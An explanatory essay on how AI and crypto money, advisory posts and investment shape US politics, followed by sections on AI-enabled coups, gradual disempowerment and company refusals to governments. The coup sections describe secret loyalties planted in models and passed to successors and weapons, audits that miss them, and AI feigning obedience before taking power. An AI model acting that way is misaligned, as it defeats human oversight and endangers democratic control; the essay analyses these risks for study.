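Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future, announced after the midterms that it had supported the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A committee can reach a high success rate by giving modest sums to candidates who will win anyway, which also earns it some goodwill from them.

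Losses are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Committees spend the most where a race is close or their candidate is in trouble, so a large sum may be a sign of a weak candidate. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that by the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI money supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. Some of those candidates might have lost by more without the money.

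To separate the effect of campaign spending from differences between candidates, the economist Steven Levitt studied House of Representatives races in which the same two candidates met more than once. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), he compared the change in their spending with the change in their votes and found that extra spending had very little effect. Spending may matter more in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and often know little about the candidates. That could be one reason why the AI networks spent so much more of their money there.

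### What donors get from politicians

A donor can gain influence even if the money changes no votes in the election, because politicians may want to keep the donor happy or avoid becoming the next target.

Most studies find little sign that donations buy votes in Congress. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of political committees' donations and legislators' votes. In about three quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or seemed to push legislators to vote against what donors wanted. The legislators' own views, their party and their voters explained much more of how they voted.

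*Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) examined very close elections, in which luck largely decides who wins. It found no evidence that companies that had donated to the winner became more valuable than companies that had donated to the loser.

The evidence that money buys access is stronger. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people coming were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors.

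These studies mainly cover ordinary donations, which the law limits to a few thousand dollars. A super PAC can spend $8 million against one person, and there is no equally good evidence on how that affects other lawmakers. If it frightens them, the effect would be bills they never propose. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they have less to fear now that it has spent $64 million in Ohio and failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

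### Musk in the Department of Government Efficiency

After supporting Trump, Musk got a job in his administration. Two months before the election, Trump had endorsed Musk's idea for a cost-cutting body, and on his first day in office he created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. He ordered agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. DOGE's staff gained access to systems that handle federal payments, personnel files and contracts, though courts temporarily blocked some of this access.

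A White House official told a court in February 2025 that Musk was a senior adviser with no authority to make decisions himself. But agencies fired staff and cancelled contracts at DOGE's urging because they believed the president supported it. Musk's power therefore depended much more on Trump's support than on his formal role.

Musk was a special government employee, someone the government expects to employ for no more than 130 days in any 365. Congress created the category in 1962 so that agencies could hire outside experts temporarily without making them give up their careers. Musk could keep running SpaceX and Tesla while he worked for the president.

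He was still subject to the main conflict-of-interest law, which makes it a crime for officials to take a substantial part in a "particular matter" that directly and predictably affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver. Particular matters include contracts, licences, investigations of one company and rules aimed at a single industry, but not broad policies that affect many different groups.

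Under this law, Musk could recommend shrinking the federal workforce by a tenth, but he could not help decide whether NASA should buy a SpaceX rocket. Much of what DOGE did fell between these two cases. For example, Reuters reported in February 2025 that the people dismissed from the Food and Drug Administration included some who were reviewing Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. A general order to cut recent hires would probably be lawful even if it removed these reviewers, while an order to dismiss them because of their work would not.

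Enforcing the law against Musk would have been difficult. The White House said he would recuse himself if he saw a conflict of interest. His financial disclosure was confidential, as is normal for unpaid special government employees, so outsiders could not check his judgement against his holdings. Only the Justice Department, which answers to the president, could have prosecuted him.

Democrats on a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated in April 2025 that Musk's companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential federal penalties and other liabilities when Trump took office. This gave Musk a motive to influence the agencies involved, but nobody has shown publicly that he used his access to win a particular contract or end a particular case.

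DOGE fell far short of the $2 trillion in cuts Musk had spoken of. Federal spending rose in 2025, partly because the largest programmes are set by laws that only Congress can change. Musk's influence over appointments was also fragile. On 31 May 2025, the day after his farewell at the White House, Trump withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, a billionaire friend of Musk's and a SpaceX customer, to lead NASA. Trump nominated Isaacman again that November, after he and Musk had begun to make peace, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

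### Investors and suppliers as advisers

The venture capitalist David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, serving as a special government employee. Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the AI data company Scale AI, became Trump's chief science adviser. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to work on AI policy under Kratsios.

Sacks kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI, on the grounds that he was selling most of the relevant investments and the rest were too small a part of his wealth to affect his judgement. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. A spokeswoman for Sacks said the suggestion of a conflict of interest was false.

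A waiver lets an official work legally despite a conflict of interest, but the conflict remains. People who know an industry well enough to advise on it often have money in it, so a government that refused all of them would lose a lot of expertise. But someone who has invested in hundreds of AI companies gains from almost any policy that helps the industry, even one that favours no particular company.

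Musk returned to government work on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of how the United States will fight future wars. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) reports that he leads it with Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House, and Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells autonomous weapons. They have 120 days to complete it. Hegseth said the study would cover war from underground to the space near the Moon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). Emil Michael, the official who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, supervises the study, according to *Elon Musk to Co-Lead US Project on Future of Warfare* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

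The conflict-of-interest law may have little effect on a study this broad. Advice to buy a specific SpaceX satellite would be a particular matter, but advice that the military should rely more on satellites and drones might count as general policy, even though SpaceX and Anduril would be among the main beneficiaries. Federal purchasing rules offer some protection because they can stop a company from bidding on work whose specifications it wrote, but they are less useful against advice given years before any specification exists.

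| Post | What it gave access to | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk at DOGE, 2025 | Agencies' records, computer systems, staffing and contracts | Courts, Congress's control of spending and Trump's support |
| Sacks as AI adviser, from 2025 | Drafting of the president's AI policy | The terms of his waivers, and Congress's power to ignore him |
| Musk on Project Meridian, 2026 | The Pentagon's thinking about what it will buy | A 120-day deadline and a purely advisory role |

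### How much the economy relies on AI investment

The American economy has relied heavily on AI investment. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4% of the economy. He found that growth would have been about 0.1% a year without it.

That calculation overstates how much the economy needed AI, because some of the spending had nothing to do with AI. The United States also imports many of its chips and servers, and imports don't add to its output. Furman himself pointed out that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Still, a sudden stop in the investment would hurt the economy long before other industries could grow enough to replace it.

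Companies that sell bonds to pay for data centres spread the risk further, to the pension funds and insurers that buy the bonds. These investors then have a reason to want the industry to succeed, and so do the governments that would have to deal with a crisis.

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that a government "backstop", meaning a public guarantee to repay lenders if the company could not, could make it cheaper to finance OpenAI's chips. After immediate criticism, she said the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman added the next day that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. But in a letter to the White House in October, OpenAI had asked for wider tax credits for AI infrastructure and mentioned loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain.

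Sacks answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI and that if one of the leading developers failed, others would take its place. His argument explains why a single AI developer has little structural power, but it doesn't apply to a crisis in which all of them stop investing at once.

### How to test for structural power

It is difficult to tell whether officials protect an industry because they fear losing its investment or because they agree with it. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke found a good way to separate these motives in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). They compared two governments that faced the same problem at the same time but dealt with banks that had different alternatives.

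In October 2008 both governments wanted all their big banks to accept public money, including the healthy ones. If only the weak banks took it, the public would own only the worst investments, and investors would learn which banks were in trouble. The US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, summoned the heads of nine banks and told them to accept. All nine agreed, including Wells Fargo, which objected at first but earned nearly all its money in the United States and could not risk defying its regulators.

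HSBC refused to take part in the British government's bank rescue. It earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so British regulators could do much less to hurt it. The government ended up with large stakes in the two weakest groups, RBS and Lloyds, and the rescue cost taxpayers more than the American one.

American banks were famous for their lobbying, so a theory based on lobbying would have predicted a better deal for them than for British banks. Culpepper and Reinke concluded that the deal depended on whether a bank could do without its home market. HSBC also used its structural power deliberately, by saying no, whereas in Lindblom's account such power works silently.

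Their method suggests that an AI developer has structural power over a government if it could take its investment or business elsewhere at little cost, and officials know this and give up a policy they wanted as a result. A company planning a data centre can often choose between several states, so it should have some power over local taxes and electricity prices. It loses most of that power once it has built the data centre, because it cannot move the building. A law on how developers must test models sold to the public is harder to escape, because avoiding it would mean giving up customers in that jurisdiction.

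Investment gives AI companies power over politicians only if the politicians also believe that voters want it. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Those 40 results don't fit Lindblom's assumption that voters punish officials for losing investment.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

All three kinds of influence were present in the long dispute over whether states may regulate AI. Most large developers and their investors want one national set of rules, partly because complying with fifty is expensive. Critics suspect them of wanting weak national rules, or none.

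| When | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in Trump's tax bill | The House passed it, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November and December 2025 | Similar language for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it, but state laws stayed in force |
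| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft that would override state laws for three years | Congress had not passed it by early December |

The December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and directed the commerce department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which only Congress or a court can set aside.

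Campaign money does not explain how the dispute began. Leading the Future started a month after the Senate's 99–1 vote, so it was more a response to that defeat than a cause of the attempt to override state laws. It had spent little on candidates by the time of the executive order. The Brockmans had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC by the end of 2025, but the administration had supported overriding state laws before that.

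Access to the president explains the order much better. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the renewed effort in Congress in November. When that effort failed, the White House acted within days. The order gave Sacks a part in choosing which state laws to challenge and in drafting a federal law to replace them. An adviser needs to persuade only the president to get an executive order, whereas the industry needed majorities in both houses to get a law. Several prominent Republicans, including Florida governor Ron DeSantis, opposed the policy, so Trump was not simply following his party.

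Reliance on AI investment probably made Sacks's case more persuasive. That November, Trump wrote that AI investment was driving the economy and that state regulation threatened it. His reasoning is close to what theories of structural power predict, though he could have heard it from his advisers.

The states' behaviour is better evidence on whether AI developers have structural power, and it mostly suggests that they don't. California has more leading AI developers than any other state, so it has the most to lose if they leave. In September 2025 it passed a law requiring them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and they stayed. Like Wells Fargo in 2008, they needed the market too much to leave. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order.

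The companies failed to stop regulation in California and New York, but they did help make it milder. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because he feared that it would stifle innovation. Hochul got New York's legislature to bring its bill closer to California's and to reduce the maximum fines. This fits Hacker and Pierson's view that lobbying matters most in the details of legislation.

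None of the three kinds of influence was enough to win in Congress. The industry was divided, with Anthropic opposing the ten-year ban, and many Republican state officials did not want to lose their powers to Washington. The dispute had also become too public. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that companies do best on technical subjects that voters ignore, because politicians then rely on the companies' expertise and can agree with them without political consequences. According to Rogelberg, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues for voters in 2026, but that it had risen in importance more than any other.

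Leading the Future has had little visible effect on Congress since then. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that in September 2026, three months after the group helped to defeat Bores, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before. The group may still have discouraged some bills that never became public. The proposed override of state laws has also shrunk, from ten years in 2025 to three in the draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Even so, a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

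Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the varied state laws to remain after the Democrats' midterm victory, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard along with tougher oversight. Democrats would want something in return for overriding state laws, and Trump would have to sign the bill. AI companies could then get the single set of national rules they wanted, but it could be stricter than many of the state laws they spent two years trying to remove.

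## Would more capable AI turn influence into control?

The cases so far mostly concern single decisions. Musk could slow Ukraine's drones and AI companies could soften a state law, but none of them could govern Ukraine or California. Controlling a country would mean being able to keep making its main decisions without needing other people's agreement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could give a very small group this kind of control, even in an established democracy.

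The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers and executives now need many people's cooperation.
2. Advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. A few people may control the best AI.
4. They could then act without anyone else's consent.
5. Existing checks would not stop them in time.

In Emerson's terms, soldiers, officials and employees have power over a leader because the leader depends on them. AI that could replace them would end that dependence.

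Davidson and colleagues describe three things that would make a coup more likely:

- *Singular loyalty*: institutions openly use AI systems that obey one leader above everyone else.
- *Secret loyalty*: AI systems appear to serve an institution but actually work for someone else.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people have far better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A system's "loyalty" here means whose interests its training leads it to put first, whether or not it feels anything. All three risks require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the paper came out. That AI would have to outperform the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power.

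### Why leaders need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, who can refuse orders. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Richard Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the public against Nixon.

Rulers also have reason to fear the people they need. An army strong enough to protect a ruler can remove him, so some governments divide their forces among rival units, as *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) explains in a review of research on coups.

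A small group can carry out a coup if other soldiers don't stop it. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten, but both succeeded because thousands of other soldiers did not intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. Whoever seizes power also needs people to run the country afterwards.

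Leaders need much less cooperation for some narrower actions. A few engineers can change Starlink's coverage, so more capable AI would add little to Musk's power over the network. Such AI would matter far more for policing a city or collecting taxes.

### How much of the work AI could do

Surveillance is the clearest example of work that AI can already take over. Secret police once needed huge numbers of people to listen to calls and read letters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how states now need far less labour and money to watch their populations.

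For work in general, Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers a company could run by 2030. They take a forecast that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second, and divide it by estimates of what a human brain does:

- if a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second: 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million workers
- if a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second: 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion workers

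An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so even the lower estimate is equivalent to roughly 5 million people, a quarter of everyone who works in research and development worldwide. The calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does, but nobody knows whether it will. The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

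AI developers have gone furthest in automating their own work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of its codebase in September and was speeding up development of the next model. But writing code is only part of AI research, and this figure doesn't show how many of the important decisions people still make.

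AI that can write software may not be able to guard a palace or repair a power line. Robots would have to improve a great deal to match people at all physical work. Davidson and colleagues reply that a plotter would not have to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have often been enough to seize power when the rest stood aside.

A plotter would also need AI that reliably obeys. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that rapid advances had made the companies' models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). A leader who replaced his soldiers with such systems might lose power to them and would have no soldiers left to stop them.

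That should deter a careful plotter, but it gives the public little protection. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might not realise his AI was only pretending to obey. His coup could then succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself.

### Who would have the best AI

A few companies already supply most of the AI that businesses use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of large organisations' use of language models through APIs, according to a 2025 survey cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

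Davidson and colleagues think the number of leading developers will probably shrink, because training costs are rising and a government might merge the companies' work into one national project for security reasons. They also expect power to become more concentrated inside each company. Today many researchers need access to the strongest models to do their jobs. If AI did the research, an executive could limit access to themselves and a few colleagues.

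Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already have much stronger models than they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. People at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. The main reason is safety, but keeping them internal would also give a few people exclusive access to the best AI. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

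At least two rivals have such models, though, so none has a monopoly. In early December, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public one. It is further behind the unreleased models, but outsiders cannot measure how far.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of leading developers could instead grow. In one dataset, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Developers that are behind can also copy methods cheaply or steal a finished model.

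But a three-month lead may come to matter more than it does now. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. Progress would then be nine times as fast (36 ÷ 4), and a rival three months behind would lack advances that now take 27 months. The 40% is one researcher's judgement about something that has not happened, but the possibility means that today's close competition is reassuring only while AI does not greatly speed up its own development.

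### A company that seizes power

A chief executive has no army, so the most distinctive route for a company is to supply one. Davidson and colleagues describe how this might work:

1. The company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. He tells them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models.
3. Those models help to design later ones and pass the loyalty on.
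4. The military buys weapons that run on the company's AI, or that its AI designed.
5. When he gives the order, the weapons obey him instead of their commanders.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside tests rarely detected secret loyalties in small experimental models, while checks of the training data found them reliably. A company could therefore make an inspection much less useful by refusing to show its training data.

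The plan could fail at every step. An employee could expose it before the company had replaced its staff. The military could buy from several developers, and a rival's AI might find the hidden loyalty. The executive would be most likely to succeed if he had a long lead over everyone who might inspect his models. Without one, he would have to fool other companies and at least one government for years.

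He might instead hack the military's autonomous weapons or build his own in automated factories. Davidson and colleagues consider a secret arms build-up by a chief executive less plausible because it would be very risky.

Companies have ruled territory before. Singh and Reuel mention the British East India Company, which by the 19th century had its own army and collected taxes. But it operated under a charter from the British state, which took over its Indian territories in 1858 after a large rebellion. The company's conquests gave it much less power over the British government than over the people it ruled.

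### A head of state with obedient AI

A president or prime minister already has much of what the chief executive lacks, including lawful authority over the armed forces or the ministers who direct them. The main obstacle to misusing that authority is that soldiers and officials may refuse illegal orders.

An AI system refuses an order only if its training leads it to. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that hurriedly buys robots during a crisis. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do if his order conflicts with the law. Soldiers may hesitate when a president and a court disagree, but a thousand copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice.

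AI could also help a head of state weaken democracy without a coup. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI workers, a president could have every opponent's tax return examined and every minor offence prosecuted. Each case might be lawful even if singling out opponents was not.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that AI makes such a leader more capable but also dependent on whoever provides it. A company could refuse to help, or could train its models not to. This dependence protects the public much less once the government runs its own copy of a model, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The main remaining protection is then the model's training, which the government may be able to change.

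A head of state therefore seems more likely to seize power than a company acting alone. The leader would have fewer institutions to defeat and could present each step as an ordinary use of the office. An AI company might help willingly, give in to threats, or not know how the leader was using its product.

### A slow loss of public influence

The public could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century.

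If AI did most of the work, this second reason would disappear. A state could raise its money from AI companies, run its offices with AI and rely on automated police. A company or country that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that did not. The winners could then spend their profits lobbying against limits on automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep their votes and even grow richer while having less and less effect on what happens.

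The owners of AI companies would not necessarily be in control at the end of this process, because they too might come to approve decisions they could no longer understand.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on the motives of governments and companies, and compare AI to oil. A state funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens because it does not need their taxes. They expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale, because it could replace workers, whom oil companies still need.

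Their own evidence shows that this outcome is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman reduced deaths of young children from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think that rulers with oil money decide how much to spend on the public based on the threats they face. If they are right, automated surveillance and policing would be especially dangerous, because a ruler who could easily suppress protests would have less reason to spend on the public.

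Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Voters also still have a good deal of influence over the AI industry, as the November votes against data centres showed.

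*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that votes may count for less once governments no longer need voters for anything else. Nobody can test this yet, because every democracy so far has needed its citizens' work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI developers need stable electricity, chip supplies and investors, and might struggle to keep improving their models in a country whose institutions were failing.

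### Whether the checks would work in time

Anyone who predicts permanent control has to explain why every way of reversing it would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about concentrated power in general and argues that such power is not enough to establish a catastrophe.

A government can use police, soldiers and courts against a company. It also controls the land and electricity that data centres need, and a company cannot hide a building that uses hundreds of megawatts. Singh and Reuel consider cutting an AI company off from the grid one of the state's most powerful options. They also cite a scholar, Coroado, who does not expect big technology companies to replace states but thinks these companies may sometimes capture or ignore them.

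Davidson and colleagues reply that these measures may come too late. Antitrust cases often take years, and American law allows monopolies won without anti-competitive conduct. An executive could use the delay to hide assets in subsidiaries and lobby for more time. A government might also hesitate if it depended on the company's AI, as US officials hesitated over SpaceX's contracts in 2025.

Some checks worked much faster than others in 2026. A judge blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic within four weeks, but six weeks after the first Starshield limits, Congress still could not find out who had ordered them. If AI progress became several times faster, a six-week wait for such basic facts would matter more.

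None of the disputes so far has come close to rule by a company. Musk, for example, could not stop a bill he opposed. These cases are good evidence that founders do not control governments now, but weaker evidence about the future, because none of them involved AI that could replace an army or a civil service.

The checks can probably stop a company acting alone, as long as the government and rival developers have comparable AI. They are weaker against a head of state, who directs the police and prosecutors who would have to enforce the law against him. Courts, legislators and regional governments can still resist him, as can his own officials unless he has replaced them.

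### What AI leaders say about handing over decisions

People might also give AI authority willingly. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that there was a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. She cited Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

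Other leaders had publicly argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its original article.

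This dispute shows only what the speakers say they believe. It is not evidence that AI could govern well or that any company plans to let it. The speakers all sell competing products, and their stated positions are close. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI should stay under human control, and Amodei says he wants the same.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task may also be hard to maintain, because governing includes tasks such as drafting laws, deciding who qualifies for a benefit and advising ministers on budgets. If AI did all of these, elected politicians would still formally be in charge but might not be able to judge what they were approving, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

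According to Mills, Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. This bears on the risk of a coup because Davidson and colleagues expect this kind of military competition to push armies into automating too quickly. The remark also suggests that a company that refuses to support such weapons today may support them later.

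### What would raise or lower concern

| What to watch | More worrying | Less worrying | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer's advantage | It grows as AI speeds up research | Rivals keep catching up within months | Open-weight models are close to the best public models; the gap to unreleased ones is unknown |
| Access to the strongest models | A few executives can use them without anyone monitoring them | Many staff, outside inspectors and several public bodies have access | Anthropic and OpenAI staff are debating whether to keep future models internal |
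| Who develops new models | AI does nearly everything, with little human review | Separate human teams check each stage | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code |
| Military AI | Weapons from one supplier obey one person | Several suppliers, with control divided among many officers | The Pentagon has several suppliers for classified work |
| Where governments get their money | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on people's work | People's work still pays for most public spending | No sign yet of a large shift |

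The last of these would be the easiest for the public to follow. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and Drago and Laine say that a rise in the company share towards such figures would show the intelligence curse taking hold. But this would be a late warning, and only of the slow loss of influence, because a coup could happen before tax revenue changed.

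Some other signs are easy to misread. An army may buy from five contractors that all used the same developer's AI to design their weapons, so a hidden loyalty in that AI could affect all five contractors' weapons. A developer that stops releasing its best models may be protecting the public, or its executives may be gaining an advantage over everyone else, perhaps without intending to. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know who inside the company can use those models, what they use them for and who monitors that use.

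## Should a private company be able to say no to a government?

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, the companies that train the models will gain some of their power to refuse. SpaceX already has a similar power over Ukraine's drones.

The courts in the Anthropic case ruled on what the Pentagon may do to a supplier, but did not decide whether a supplier should have any say in how a government uses its product. There are two main positions on that question.

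### The argument from elections

1. Decisions about war and public safety can cost citizens their lives, so whoever makes them should answer to the citizens.
2. Voters can remove the officials who make these decisions, or the president who appointed them. They cannot remove a company's chief executive.
3. A supplier that blocks a lawful use of its product is making part of the decision itself.
4. Suppliers should therefore leave all lawful uses to officials.

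Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, holds a strong version of this view. He said in an interview that a defence company that applies stricter rules than the law does when choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He has also argued that even a contract term banning the targeting of innocent civilians is a problem, because somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian, and the term would give the supplier a say in that.

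An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) points out that nobody asks the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path. Meyerson (2026) makes a similar point from the left in *SpaceX Is a De Facto Government Agency. It Should Be Nationalized*, writing that Boeing built the bombers that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki but had no part in deciding to use them.

The third premise is weaker when a company merely declines a contract, because officials can use another supplier. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, compares such a company to someone who won't join the army because he distrusts how it would use him. Few people would call that refusal undemocratic. But a satellite company, unlike any single recruit, may be indispensable.

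The second premise assumes that voters know what officials have done. With military AI, they often don't, and they still don't know who ordered the Starshield limits.

*Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. This shows the restrictions are popular, but the same people might prefer Congress to write them.

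In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. Wiblin replies that this may predict what governments do but does not justify it. He also doubts that fear of a company with that much power motivated the Pentagon, which punished one AI developer while buying from its rivals.

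### The argument from conscience

1. Nobody has to take part in serious wrongdoing because a government asks.
2. People keep this right when they work through a company, so a company may decline to sell its work.
3. An abusive government needs help from many people and companies.
4. If all of them can refuse safely, abuses become harder to carry out.
5. Governments should therefore let suppliers refuse, and should not punish them for it.

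The first two premises draw on freedom of conscience and freedom of contract, the right to choose whom to deal with and on what terms. Anthropic's chief executive appealed to both in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another contractor. The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no* defends the refusal as ordinary free enterprise.

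The fourth premise is true only in some cases. Suppose five companies could each help with an abuse, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing (the numbers are invented):

- if the government needs all five, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%
- if it needs only one, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%

After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency asked phone companies for their customers' call records. Qwest refused because the agency had no warrant, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. Each company held different records, so Qwest's refusal protected its own customers even though AT&T cooperated. One AI model can usually replace another more easily than one company's call records could replace another's, so Anthropic's refusal kept the company out of the uses it objected to but may not have prevented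 those uses.

### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody else has unchecked control over your choices. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) starts from Isaiah Berlin's comparison of freedom to a set of open doors and adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Even if he never shuts one, people get through only because he lets them. Roman writers thought a slave with a kind master was unfree for the same reason.

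On this view, Ukraine is worse off for depending on Musk's goodwill even when Starlink works perfectly. Pettit suggests asking whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ukraine's efforts to win Musk over after the Kherson outage suggest that its leaders could not do this with him. Pettit's theory is mainly about citizens within one country, but he has also argued that whole peoples should be free from domination by multinational bodies.

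Domination is greatest when the powerful party can interfere with little difficulty or danger, so a good rival supplier or an enforceable contract reduces it. A baker who can turn customers away doesn't dominate them if there is another bakery next door.

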